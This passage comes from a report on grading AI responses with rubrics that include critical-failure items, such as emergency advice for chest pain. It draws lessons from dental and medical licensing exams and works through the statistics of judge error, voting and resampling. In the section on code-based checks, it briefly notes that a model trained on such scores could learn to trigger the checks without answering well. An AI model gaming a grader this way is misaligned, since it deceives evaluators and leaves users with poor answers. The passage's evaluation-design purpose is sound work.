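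A quotation is easier to verify. If the judge marks the emergency advice as given, we can require it to copy the sentence that gives the advice, and a simple program can confirm that the sentence appears in the response. This would catch a judge that credits the response with advice it doesn't contain, but not one that quotes a real sentence and misreads it, such as "you don't need to call an ambulance". A judge that wrongly marks the advice as missing has nothing to quote, so that error needs a different check, such as having a second judge search for the advice. Pan and colleagues tested explanations in general, so the gains they found can't be attributed to quotations alone.

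Showing the judge some graded examples can also help. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on university chemistry answers, comparing the judge's verdicts with 819 yes/no verdicts by human graders. Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of them without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. An earlier, much smaller model trained on this kind of grading reached 86.8%. For a critical item that appears in thousands of prompts, training a dedicated judge may be worth the effort.

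### Checks written as code

Some items don't need a language model at grading time. In ExecRubrics, published in August 2026, Dhole and colleagues had language models translate written criteria into short Python programs. Each program can look for phrases, detect negation, recognise names or apply different rules depending on the question. A model writes the program once, and the program then runs on every response. The same response always gets the same result, and anyone who can read code can see why.

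The fastest set of programs took an average of 0.009 seconds per response, about 192 times faster than a Qwen model reading the written criteria, which took 1.7 seconds. Accuracy varied by subject. On judging the quality of arguments, the best programs picked the preferred response 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the Qwen judge and 90% for GPT-5.5 without a rubric. On HealthBench questions, the best programs did so 53% of the time, about the same as the Qwen judge and well below GPT-5.5.

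These figures measure how often a whole set of checks picks the better of two responses, so they don't give the error rate for any single item. The generated code also contained mistakes, such as a function that declared a maximum score of 20 although its parts added up to 19. If the score is used in training, a model could learn to trigger the checks without giving a good answer.

Code works well for critical items with an exact test, such as whether a balance sheet balances, a file exists or a calculated dose stays below a limit. The emergency advice is harder to check with code. A program that searches for "call 911" would fail a response containing "ring 999" and might pass one containing "there is no need to call 911". A longer list of phrases and a negation check would fix those two cases, but the author would still have to test the program on many real responses before using it to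 decide grades.

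## What licensing and clinical examinations have found

Licensing boards used critical-failure rules long before anyone applied them to language models. Their results are relevant to two questions that AI benchmarks have hardly tested: whether graders agree that a critical error occurred, and whether a critical item provides information that the total score does not. The candidates were people, often doing manual tasks, so the findings apply to AI judges only by analogy.

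### Examinations that one mistake can fail

*Gating items* (Judd, 2009) collected examples from about a dozen occupations. Failing a gating item fails the candidate on the whole test, while passing it only allows the rest of the score to count. In the US flight test for pilots, a candidate has three tries to land the plane. If none succeeds, the examiner takes the controls and fails the candidate, however good the earlier manoeuvres were. A massage therapist who starts without asking whether the client is in pain also fails. Other writers call these "go/no-go" items, and Childs and colleagues, who studied a medical licensing examination, call them "killer" items.

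Many clinical examinations use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) format. Candidates rotate through stations, each with a set task, such as taking a medical history from an actor playing a patient. An examiner at each station watches and fills in a checklist. The Nigerian programme with separate thresholds for critical and other steps worked this way.

Iran's national OSCE for medical graduates labels whole stations as critical, and a candidate's result depends partly on how many critical and non-critical stations they fail. *Gaps in the Clinical Competency of Medical School Graduates* (Mastour, Emadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) analysed the scores of 266 graduates in Mashhad. The graduates averaged 15.76 out of 20 on critical stations and 15.94 on the others. The difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so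 the graduates were no stronger on the essential skills than on the rest. Two thirds of the station scores came from critical stations, so the label did little to single out the skills that matter most.

Judd recommends using gating items much more sparingly, for single actions with catastrophic results such as a patient's death or a crane's collapse. An expert panel should agree unanimously on each item. If the panel is divided, Judd suggests giving the item a large weight instead.

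### The dental licensing study

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a practical examination for dentists run by a group of US states. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011) analysed one year of results, in which 284 candidates completed 882 procedures. The procedures were amalgam (metal alloy) fillings, composite (tooth-coloured resin) fillings, crowns, and root canals.

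Three examiners usually inspect each piece of work independently, and an error counts only if at least two of them record it. Ordinary errors lower the candidate's total, which must reach a pass mark, while a critical error fails the procedure outright. In endodontics, every error is critical. When a candidate prepares a tooth for a filling, however, leaving the cavity slightly the wrong shape is an ordinary error, because the candidate will probably correct it when placing the filling. Drilling deep enough to expose the root is a critical error, because the tooth can no longer take a filling and needs a crown.

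The table combines the study's counts. An observed error is one that at least one examiner recorded, and a confirmed error is one that at least two recorded. The correlation is between the numbers of critical and ordinary errors.

| | Amalgam | Composite | Crowns | All three | Endodontics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 275 | 276 | 160 | 711 | 171 |
| Failed on ordinary errors only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | – |
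| Failed on critical errors only | 7 | 11 | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Failed on both | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | – |
| Correlation | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.38 | – |
| Critical errors observed | 44 | 46 | 21 | 111 | 169 |
| Critical errors confirmed | 17 (39%) | 11 (24%) | 6 (29%) | 34 (31%) | 77 (46%) |

Outside endodontics, candidates failed 31 procedures. Ordinary errors were enough to fail nine of these, and the other 22 failed only because of critical errors, so the critical-failure rule more than tripled the number of failures.

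Davis-Becker and Buckendahl report that the critical items and the ordinary total gave the same pass or fail result for 96% of procedures. Nearly all of that agreement comes from candidates who passed on both. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is only 0.26, and only 5 of the 31 failures (16%) were on both measures.

One in five endodontics procedures ended in failure, compared with about one in 23 elsewhere. Treating every endodontics error as critical may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the higher failure rate, because 99% of candidates passed endodontics under the same rule in 2009 (Buckendahl and Davis-Becker, 2012, *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*).

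The 2009 results support the finding that critical errors cause most failures. Minor errors alone accounted for 19% of failures in amalgam, 8% in crowns and none in composite. These percentages are based on few failing candidates, because about 500 people took each examination and 92% to 99% passed.

### How often examiners confirmed a critical error

Examiners in the 2011 study observed 280 critical errors across all four procedures, and a second examiner confirmed 111 (40%). The confirmation rate for ordinary errors was 23%. The paper's text describes all 280 critical errors as confirmed, but its table lists 280 as the number observed.

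Critical errors seem easier to agree on than ordinary ones. But much of the gap comes from endodontics, which has no ordinary errors to compare. In the other three procedures, examiners confirmed 31% of critical errors and 23% of ordinary ones. Most critical errors that one trained examiner recorded did not count, because neither colleague had recorded the same error.

This can happen for two reasons. The lone examiner may have recorded an error that wasn't there, or the other two may have overlooked a real one. Suppose that all 280 errors were real and that each examiner had the same independent chance *q* of noticing any of them. The share of observed errors that a second examiner confirms would then be

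$$\frac{3q^2(1-q)+q^3}{1-(1-q)^3}$$

This equals 40% when *q* is about 36%. At that rate, at least two of the three examiners notice a real critical error only 30% of the time, so 70% of such errors would go unconfirmed under the rule. If most of the unconfirmed errors were instead examiners' mistakes, the rule prevented many false fails. The study compares the examiners only with one another, so it can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

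The examiners' pass/fail decisions show a similar contrast. Individual examiners agreed with the official result 96% of the time when a candidate passed a procedure, but 65% of the time when the candidate failed for a critical error. The 65% figure apparently leaves out examiners who had not seen the stage where the error occurred, since the raw counts (177 of 316 decisions) give 56%. Some of the agreement is automatic, because an error counts only if at least two examiners record it.

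Scores also depend on which cases a candidate happens to get, and adding examiners would not change that. Boulet, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Reliability and Validity of a Simulation-based Acute Care Skills Assessment*, tested 24 medical students and 13 first-year residents on emergencies simulated with a life-sized mannequin. Each participant had five minutes to diagnose and begin treating each of six simulated patients, including a 61-year-old man with crushing chest pain. Four raters scored video recordings against checklists of fewer than 20 actions.

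The scores were moderately reliable, and their reliability depended most on which emergencies were used and how many. The heart attack was the easiest case and the brain haemorrhage the hardest. Boulet and colleagues conclude that estimating someone's ability accurately takes many cases from across the field. A candidate's result on a critical item in one case is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle another. Each extra case for human candidates takes time, equipment and examiners, whereas it is much easier to test a language model on hundreds of different emergencies.

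### Two readings of a low correlation

Test developers normally expect an item to correlate with the rest of the test. If candidates who do well overall are no more likely to pass an item, it may not belong on the test. Critical errors in composite fillings do poorly by that standard, because their correlation with ordinary errors was only 0.06. But a low correlation can mean either that the item measures something separate and important or that it measures little except noise.

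Judd retells a case better explained by separate measurement. The Navy selected sonar trainees by combining several test scores, and many of them failed the training because they were poor at judging tones. Their high scores for mechanical comprehension had hidden this weakness in the total. The Navy eventually set separate cutoffs. Similarly, the 11 candidates who failed composite fillings may have been generally competent people who each did something dangerous.

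The dental data also fit the explanation that errors were recorded unreliably. If examiners can't agree whether an error occurred, the recorded errors can't correlate strongly with anything else. Composite fillings had both the lowest correlation and the lowest confirmation rate, 24%. Crowns were in the middle on both measures, and amalgam fillings were highest. Unreliable recording would produce this order, but three procedures are too few to establish a pattern.

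Rare failures also keep the correlation low, even for a perfect item. Judd says that 95% to 98% of candidates usually pass a gating item, and that its correlation with the total is then likely to be near zero. Suppose that total scores follow a bell curve and that the candidates who fail the item are exactly those with the lowest totals. If a share *p* of candidates pass, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

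where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve that separates the two groups and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve there. An item that half the candidates pass would have a correlation of 0.80, and one that 97% pass would have 0.40. An item on which only one response in a thousand fails would have about 0.11. A developer who deletes items because of low correlations would therefore delete many checks for rare, serious failures.

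The way the dental errors cluster suggests another explanation for the difference between the two kinds of filling. Each of the 11 failed composite procedures contained one confirmed critical error. The 11 failed amalgam procedures contained 17 in total, and four of those procedures would also have failed on ordinary errors. A few candidates who did almost everything badly could account for much of the 0.55 in amalgam. The composite failures look more like isolated slips by the candidates or the examiners.

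Davis-Becker and Buckendahl suggest predicting how critical and ordinary errors will be related, then checking the prediction against the data. For an AI rubric, we can also examine responses that fail the critical item but have high total scores. If experts who haven't seen the judge's verdicts agree that these responses are unsafe, the item identifies a problem that the total score doesn't. If the experts disagree with the judge or with one another, the rubric's author should reword the item or change the judge before using the item to decide grades.

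### Dangerous answers in written examinations

An ordinary score on a multiple-choice examination treats all wrong answers alike, though one may be harmless and another would injure a patient. Webster and colleagues studied the dangerous options that candidates chose in a 1980s subspecialty examination of the American Board of Internal Medicine. According to Buckendahl and Davis-Becker, candidates who chose dangerous options also did poorly on the rest of the examination.

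That finding supports the content of the items, because candidates who made dangerous choices also tended to have weak knowledge. It also weakens the case for a separate rule, because an ordinary pass mark would already fail many of these candidates. A critical-failure rule changes the most results when dangerous answers are unrelated to the total score, as with composite fillings. The rule is also hardest to defend with statistics in those cases, so evidence from outside the examination is especially valuable.

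Such answers may not predict dangerous practice. *Assessment of Competency in Anesthesiology* (2022) cites researchers who looked for signs of dangerous clinical performance in residents' anaesthesiology examinations and found no direct correlation with measures of the same residents' actual performance. According to the article, standard examinations can generally predict clinical performance, so the doubt is only about using them to identify dangerous doctors. Dangerous performance may be too rare or too hard to measure for a correlation to appear.

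According to Judd, one reason written answers can mislead is that people do not always do what they know they should. Nearly every database administrator could choose the right backup schedule for a transactional database from four options. Yet in a practical examination that includes a deliberate system crash, some candidates lose everything because they made no backup. A language model could likewise choose "call an ambulance" from a list but leave that advice out of a long reply about chest pain. A developer who wants to know whether the model gives the advice should therefore grade its open-ended responses.

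In *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017) asked 330 fifth-year medical students to state how certain they were of their answers in a multiple-choice examination, and also examined whether the students avoided potentially unsafe options. A dangerous answer is more concerning when the student is confident, since a student who has doubts may ask for help. Language model responses also differ in how confident they sound, and a rubric could distinguish a dangerous instruction stated as fact from one that comes with a clear recommendation to consult a doctor first.

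### Weights and penalties

Some examinations use weights or negative points to reflect danger, without an automatic failure. Boulet and colleagues weighted each action in their simulated emergencies from 1 to 4 by its importance for the patient, so four actions of the lowest weight offset missing one of the highest. For computer-simulated cases in Step 3 of the US Medical Licensing Examination, Floreck and colleagues described a stricter approach, with larger weights and negative points for dangerous actions.

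Other scoring rules can undo the penalty for a dangerous choice. In *Comparison of electronic versus conventional assessment methods in ophthalmology residents*, the general scale runs from −5 for a life-threatening choice to +5 for an absolutely essential one. A choice that is both harmful and ineffective scores −3, and a merely useless one scores −1. Within a set of questions, one absolutely essential choice therefore cancels one life-threatening choice.

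If the total for a set is negative, the examiners raise it to zero. A resident who scores −5 on the first set and +7 on the second finishes with 7 points, not 2. The rule stops one bad case from ruining the whole examination, which is fair when an early mistake leads to several others. But a resident who makes a life-threatening choice and gets nothing else right in that case scores the same as someone who left the case blank.

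Evidence that penalties improve pass/fail decisions is limited even for ordinary multiple-choice questions. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* (2026) cites a review that found 21 ways of scoring single-choice questions, with between −3 and +1 points per question. Most examiners who use penalties want to discourage guessing, but penalties can make the score depend partly on candidates' willingness to take risks, which the examination isn't supposed to measure. These studies concern penalties for any wrong answer, so they provide little evidence about a penalty for one dangerous act, but they do show that examiners can't assume a penalty makes pass/fail decisions more accurate.

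### Pass marks where safety matters

Even with good items and weights, examiners must decide what total score is enough to pass. In the widely used Angoff method, expert judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass. They estimate that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly, and the average of the estimates becomes the pass mark. The Hofstee method also takes into account the lowest and highest failure rates the judges would accept.

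Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments*, consider both methods inappropriate when patient safety is a concern, because a borderline candidate may not be safe and an agreed failure rate does not benefit patients. They used a newer method, Mastery Angoff, which follows an argument by Yudkowsky and colleagues. In it, judges imagine a trainee who is well prepared to work safely with little or no supervision.

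Twelve physicians used this method for a 35-question test on interpreting heart monitors. Their estimates averaged 86.2%, so a trainee needed 31 correct answers to pass. By that standard, 28 of the 30 residents and all 14 cardiology fellows who had answered the questions in a pilot without special training would have failed. A passing score this high is easier to justify when people who fail can practice more and try again, as they could here, than when failure ends a career. Similarly, AI developers can often keep working on a model that fails and then test it again.

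The judges then saw how the pilot group had done on each question and made new estimates. The average estimate changed only slightly, to 86.9%, and the pass mark stayed at 31. Poor pilot results made little difference on questions that a judge had first expected nearly every trainee to answer correctly. Prenner and colleagues call these questions "must know" items and see poor results on them as a gap in the training.

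Even so, the pass mark is compensatory. A trainee can miss any four of the 35 questions and still pass, even if the judges consider all four indispensable. To prevent this, examiners would have to require the indispensable items separately, as the Nigerian programme did with its critical steps.

In a short rubric, a high pass mark can make an item critical without a separate rule. Suppose experts expect a safe response to the chest-pain question to give the emergency advice every time, meet each 5-point item 90% of the time and meet each 2-point item half the time. The pass mark is then

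$$\frac{10(1.0) + 20(0.9) + 10(0.5)}{40} = 82.5\%$$

A response without the emergency advice can score at most 75%, so it fails. Response B includes the advice but also fails, because it lacks too many of the other items. The pass mark rules out every response without the emergency advice only because that advice is worth a quarter of the points.

Judges can also give too much weight to performance data. Prenner and colleagues describe an experiment with the US Medical Licensing Examination in which judges changed their estimates to fit the data, even when the researchers had deliberately altered it. Rubric authors could make the same mistake by deciding that an item can't be critical because most models omit it. They should choose the critical items before looking at any models' scores, and later remove one only because of its content or wording.

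Asking experts what is essential does not always produce a workable pass mark. *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations* (Hughes, Schumacher and Wright, 1984) compared four methods for setting a pass mark on a written clinical examination. All except one, called Essential Content, gave similar and practical results. The study is old and concerns multiple-choice questions, but it is a reason to test any pass mark based on essential content before relying on it.

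### Five areas to examine before using a critical item

Buckendahl and Davis-Becker name five areas that a testing organisation should examine before it fails candidates for a single error: program design, domain analysis, item development, reliability and standard setting. Much of their advice also applies to grading AI responses, but some of it depends on facts about human candidates.

Program design starts with what the result will be used for. A critical item is easier to justify in a compulsory licence than in a voluntary certificate, because the licence protects the public from incompetent practitioners. A decision to release a medical chatbot resembles the licence, and a general leaderboard is closer to the certificate. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker also suggest looking for unacceptable acts in disciplinary cases and complaints to licensing boards. AI developers can use incident reports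 and user complaints in the same way.

Examiners' practice of inferring future conduct from one failure applies less well to AI models. A dental examiner sees a candidate prepare a few teeth and must decide whether that person may treat patients for years. An AI developer can give a model the same prompt a thousand times and measure how often it omits the emergency advice. One omission is enough to fail a response, but the developer should judge the model by how often it makes that error. The dental examination also uses real patients for fillings, so a critical error can injure someone during the test. A developer can avoid that risk by grading responses to invented patients.

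Domain analysis is a check on whether an item matters in the job. The dental program carries out a job analysis about every five years, and such analyses often include a survey of working practitioners. A similar survey is possible for an AI tool that drafts one type of contract. A general assistant answers too many kinds of questions for one list to cover, so checklist writers have to decide which items are critical for each question or narrow class of questions.

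The most useful part of this step is a test of whether the error can be corrected. Preparing the wrong tooth is a critical error because the dentist can't put back the healthy material removed. An imperfectly prepared cavity isn't a critical error, since dentists routinely correct these before placing the filling. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker use the test to question some items on the dental program's list. For example, a candidate fails for producing an unreadable X-ray, but a practising dentist would probably take another.

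Whether an error in an AI response can be corrected also depends on who will read the response. Leaving out emergency advice could be an ordinary error in a draft for a doctor, who would add it, but a critical one in a reply to a patient, who may not know that anything is missing.

Item writers should link each item to the job, consider the harm that a failure could cause and write a precise scoring guide. In Judd's example, a landscape architect has to trim a bush with a chainsaw. "Appropriate safety gear" leaves too much to the examiner's judgment, so the criterion should name the helmet, goggles, gloves, safety boots and chaps. The same advice applies to AI judges, although a response may then need a separate criterion for each requirement.

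Checklist writers also need to check for missing items. *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a systematic review of checklists for medical procedures, many of which did not assess important safety steps such as handwashing. Experts may leave out steps they take for granted.

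Judd also says that examiners must not fail candidates who simply misunderstood the instructions. For AI responses, this applies to requirements that a model could not infer, such as a particular file format, but not to the emergency advice. A user with chest pain may not know to ask for that advice, and the test is partly meant to measure whether the model recognises the need for it.

Buckendahl and Davis-Becker stress that a single yes/no item has very low reliability, so a critical error needs independent confirmation. The dental program's two-of-three rule is easy to copy with AI judges because repeated grading is cheap, but independence is harder to achieve because AI judges often share the same mistakes. Developers should also keep the unconfirmed reports, since the dental study shows how many there can be. Having experts review a sample would show whether the rule is mainly preventing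 false fails or discarding real failures.

Standard setting includes deciding how many false passes and false fails to accept. Licensing boards tend to prefer failing some qualified candidates over passing unqualified ones. That preference has a limit, because a dentist who is wrongly failed can lose a job and may challenge the result in court. No one loses a job when an AI response is wrongly failed, so a developer who uses critical items to select responses for human review can accept many false fails. The limit should be much stricter for a published ranking, because false fails may be more common for one model's writing style than for another's, which could rank the safer model lower.

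## How grading errors add up in a pass/fail decision

A rubric with a critical-failure rule usually has several critical items, and a false fail on any one of them fails the whole response. The final decision can therefore be much less reliable than the verdicts on individual items.

Test developers evaluate such a decision by its accuracy and consistency. Decision accuracy is how often the pass or fail matches the result the candidate truly deserves. Decision consistency is how often two equivalent gradings agree. Consistency is straightforward to estimate from two repeated measurements (Lee, 2022). Examiners seldom have these, but an AI developer can get them by running the judge again. Accuracy is harder to measure because it requires the true result. For AI responses, the nearest substitute is a label that several experts have agreed on.

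High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake on every run.

### Five critical items and one judge

Suppose a rubric has five critical items and a response meets all of them. The judge has a false-fail rate of 5% on each item, and its errors are independent. The response passes only if the judge gets all five right. With *k* critical items and a false-fail rate *f*, the chance of a wrong fail is

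$$1-(1-f)^k = 1-0.95^5 = 22.6\%$$

A judge that is right 95% of the time on each item thus fails more than one sound response in five. Two independent gradings of such a response agree only 65% of the time, with both passing it in 59.9% of cases and both failing it in 5.1%.

With five critical items, the developer would need a false-fail rate of about 1% on each item to keep wrong fails at 5% overall. The banking judges described earlier had rates of 7% to 16% across all criteria. At 10% per item, a sound response would fail 41% of the time.

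Extra items also reduce missed failures. Suppose a response misses one of the five items and the judge catches such a failure 80% of the time. The response fails 84% of the time rather than 80%, because the judge sometimes overlooks the real fault but wrongly fails one of the other four items. In those cases the final decision is correct, but a developer who reads the item verdicts will try to fix the wrong thing.

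### Requiring two of three judges to agree

Wrong fails become much rarer if an item counts as failed only when at least two of three judges say so. For independent judges with a 5% false-fail rate, the rate on one item falls to

$$3f^2(1-f)+f^3 = 0.725\%$$

and the chance of wrongly failing a sound response with five critical items falls from 22.6% to about 3.6%.

This works best if the developer counts the votes item by item, as the dental licensing programme does. If the three judges instead each pass or fail the whole response and the majority decides, a sound response fails 13% of the time, because two judges can fail it over different items.

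The gain is also smaller when the judges share mistakes. In the last column of the table below, half of each judge's false fails come from a cause that affects all three judges, such as an ambiguous item or an unusual phrase.

| Critical items | One judge | Two of three, independent errors | Two of three, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
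| 10 | 40.1% | 7.0% | 23.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 13.5% | 42.0% |

Voting removes most of the errors that judges make independently but none of the errors they share. In this example, even a very large panel would wrongly fail 11.9% of sound responses when the checklist has five critical items. Rewording the ambiguous item would help more than adding judges.

Developers can measure the overlap by having the judges grade the same expert-labelled responses. If errors are independent, two particular judges with 5% false-fail rates will both wrongly fail the same item 0.25% of the time. In the shared-error example, they do so 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often.

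The two-of-three rule also changes how many real failures the grader catches. If each judge independently catches a share *q* of them, the panel catches 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, which exceeds *q* only when *q* is above one half. As with repeated runs of one judge, a 90% catch rate rises to 97%, but a 40% rate falls to 35%. A split vote on a fault that is hard to spot should therefore go to a person.

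### When few responses truly fail

In the earlier chest-pain example, half of the strict judge's fail verdicts were wrong because few responses truly failed. In general, if a share *b* of responses truly fail and the grader catches a share *s* of them, the share of correct fail verdicts is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

If 5% of responses should fail, and the grader catches 90% of those and passes 95% of the rest, about 49% of its fail verdicts are correct. The table applies the formula to other failure rates. The last column assumes three independent graders with the same error rates, two of which must agree.

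| Responses that truly fail | Responses that one grader fails | Correct fail verdicts, one grader | Correct fail verdicts, two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% | 97% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% | 88% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% | 12% |

Pass verdicts are much more reliable. When 5% of responses truly fail, only about 0.6% of those that the single grader passes should have failed. That may still be too many for a medical chatbot with millions of users.

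The second column shows how false fails compress the differences between models. A model that truly fails on 1% of prompts is five times as safe as one that fails on 5%, but their reported failure rates are 5.9% and 9.3%. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct a reported rate *r*:

$$b = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

For the safer model, this gives (5.85% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 1%. However, when failures are rare, the corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-fail rate. If that rate is 4% rather than 5%, the same reported figure implies a true failure rate of about 2.2%. Evaluators therefore need more precise estimates of their graders' false-fail rates as models become safer.

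### A medical examination with three required components

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) analysed a real conjunctive decision at Heidelberg's medical school. In one term, 147 students took two written exams, one in internal and general medicine and one in clinical chemistry, and a practical exam (OSCE). They had to pass all three, and seven failed at least one.

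The scores on each component had a reliability above 0.75, which means that at least three quarters of the variation between students reflected real differences rather than chance. To find out how reliable the resulting decision was, the team used a method that Douglas (2007), in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, developed in a doctoral dissertation. Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, later published it as a journal article. It has four steps:

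1. Fit a model that separates real ability from chance. The reliability of each test shows how much of the spread in scores is due to each, and the model also includes how strongly the tests are related.
2. Simulate many students. Each has a true score on every test, plus random errors that produce the scores from one sitting and, with new errors, from a second.
3. Apply the pass rule to the true scores and to each sitting. A table of true results against one sitting shows accuracy, and a table of one sitting against the other shows consistency.
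4. Calculate measures of agreement from the tables, such as percent agreement and kappa.

The method uses the pass rule only in the third step, so it works for any rule, however complicated. For the three Heidelberg components, Möltner and colleagues calculated the tables by numerical integration rather than simulation. The accuracy table below follows from their figures.

| | Truly below standard | Truly meets standard | Total |
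|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Passes | 0.4% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| Total | 2.3% | 97.7% | 100% |

The decision is correct for about 96% of students, but passing everyone would be correct for 97.7%. The examination fails 82% of the students who are below standard and passes 97% of the others, but only 36% of the students it fails are below standard. Kappa is 0.49 for accuracy and 0.47 for consistency. Slightly more than half of the students who fail would pass an equivalent set of tests.

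The separate tests did no better than the requirement to pass all three components. Their kappas for consistency were between 0.33 and 0.41, and 60% to 65% of the students who failed a test would pass an equivalent one. About a third of students below standard on a given test passed it, while only 17% of those below standard on at least one test passed all three. This may be partly because a student who is weak in several subjects can fail on any of them.

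Möltner and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the low failure rate. When few students are below standard, most of them are only slightly below it and can pass with a little luck. Separating them from students just above the pass mark would take far more reliable tests than universities normally use. This problem may affect items such as "explains the risks adequately", where many responses are borderline, more than items such as the emergency advice, which a response either gives or leaves out.

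The results are estimates from a model, and only seven students actually failed. The method assumes that scores follow bell curves, so the team first transformed the raw scores, which did not. This moved very weak students' scores closer to the pass mark, which may make the decisions look less reliable than they were. But the model also assumes that chance errors are equally large at every score. If they are larger near the pass mark, the model overstates the accuracy.

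To improve such decisions, Möltner and colleagues suggest a first test with a pass mark high enough that few students below standard would pass. Those who fail would take a second test designed to identify which of them meet the standard. Similarly, an AI developer could use a strict judge that is cheap to run to flag possible critical failures, then check the flagged responses more carefully.

The simulation is easy to adapt to a checklist. A developer can start with expert-labeled responses, change verdicts at random according to the judge's measured error rates for each item, apply the critical-failure rule and count how often the overall result changes. If several judges share the same mistakes, their verdicts need to change together, or the simulation will make the panel look too reliable.

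### Comparisons of conjunctive and compensatory rules

Compensatory rules generally give more accurate and consistent decisions than conjunctive rules, according to earlier research summarised in *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (Ho, O'Malley and Vahid Roudsari, 2025). Douglas found in simulations that adding the scores worked well under almost all conditions, while offering several opportunities to pass had mixed effects. When scores are added, a lucky result on one test can offset an unlucky one on another, but under a conjunctive rule one unlucky result is enough to fail the candidate.

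These comparisons show how well the scores measure a given standard, but not whether a total is the right standard. A plain weighted sum would almost always pass Response A, which scores 75% but gives no emergency advice, and this consistency wouldn't help the user.

Examiners often combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum total and a minimum number of passed stations. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, call the extra requirement a conjunctive standard, a term they trace to earlier work, including Haladyna and Hess (1999). Its usual purpose is to stop candidates from passing just because they did very well at a few stations. Homer and Russell suggest that examiners also add it for reassurance, because they know their stations and checklists don't capture everything that matters.

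They also explain that turning each station's score into a pass or fail discards information, so the number of stations passed is less reliable than the total score. Requiring a candidate to pass one particular station is even harder to defend, because a single station, like a single critical item, gives too little evidence.

Homer (2023) reports in *Setting defensible minimum stations passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* that exams usually fix in advance, with little justification, the number of stations a candidate must pass. A fixed number is stricter when the stations are hard. The practical part of PLAB, the UK licensing test for doctors who qualified abroad, therefore switched in January 2024 from a fixed number, normally 10 of 16, to one calculated for each examination. Examiners plot the number of stations each candidate passed against the candidate's total score, fit a straight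 line, read off the number of stations at the pass mark for the total, and round it up.

Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, applied both versions to 32,234 results from 549 examinations.

| Result | Fixed number of stations | Adjusting number |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on both requirements | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Fails only on the number of stations | 10.6% | 5.9% |
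| Fails only on the total score | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Fails on both | 27.3% | 24.8% |

About 70% of candidates would have passed on the total score alone. The second requirement therefore changed the result for about one candidate in ten in its old form and one in 17 in its new form. Rounding also matters because the adjusting requirement averaged 9.0 of 16 stations before rounding, so a tiny difference between examinations could move it from 9 to 10. About half of the 16-station examinations required 9, and nearly all the others required 10.

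The PLAB figures show how many decisions the rule changes, but not whether those changes are correct. Finding out would require following the candidates who failed only on stations, or reassessing them independently.

A second requirement can also make no difference. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, tested 13 surgical trainees on eight simulated procedures. Nine passed on the total score, and nine passed when trainees also had to pass at least half of the procedures. Only one trainee passed all eight, so a rule that made every procedure critical would have failed the other 12. A comparison of conjunctive and compensatory scoring therefore means little unless it states how many parts a candidate must pass. With only 13 trainees, the study couldn't detect a small difference between the two rules it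 compared.

### Resits and repeated sampling

Heidelberg students can retake each component twice. Möltner and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 data sets, assuming that students learn nothing between attempts. With resits, the chance that a student who meets the standard ultimately fails drops from 3.5% to 0.2%. But 53% of students below the standard eventually pass, compared with 17% without resits. Real students study before a resit, so some of those who pass will have reached the standard by then.

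AI developers create a similar situation when they sample several responses from a model and keep one that the grader passes. Suppose a model always omits the emergency advice and the grader misses 10% of such failures. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one response passes is 27% with three responses and 81% with 16.

Unlike a lucky resit, which leaves the student's ability unchanged, sampling again may produce a better response, and the user sees only the response the developer keeps. How much this helps depends on how often the model gets the item right. If the model fails on 5% of attempts at a prompt, and the developer keeps sampling until the grader described above passes a response, the user gets a bad response about 0.6% of the time. If it fails on 90% of attempts, the figure is 49%. Repeated sampling is therefore least safe on the prompts the model fails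 most often, which are also where it is most needed. Limiting the number of attempts, and then sending the question to a person, would reduce this risk.

Anyone reporting a benchmark pass rate should say whether it refers to one attempt, the best of several attempts, or all of several attempts. When a developer uses a grader to select responses, a different judge or human experts should measure the final failure rate, because the selected responses are the most likely to have benefited from the first grader's mistakes.

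### What to report

Möltner and colleagues argue that any single index, including kappa, loses important information, and recommend using the whole two-by-two table. Douglas and Mislevy likewise found that the choice of agreement measure is central to describing accuracy. For a critical-failure rule, the table should compare the final decision with expert labels and give the number of correct fails, false fails, missed failures and correct passes. Readers can then recalculate the share of fail verdicts that are correct for their own system, where failures may be rarer than in the test set. A second table comparing two gradings of the same responses would show how consistent the grading is.

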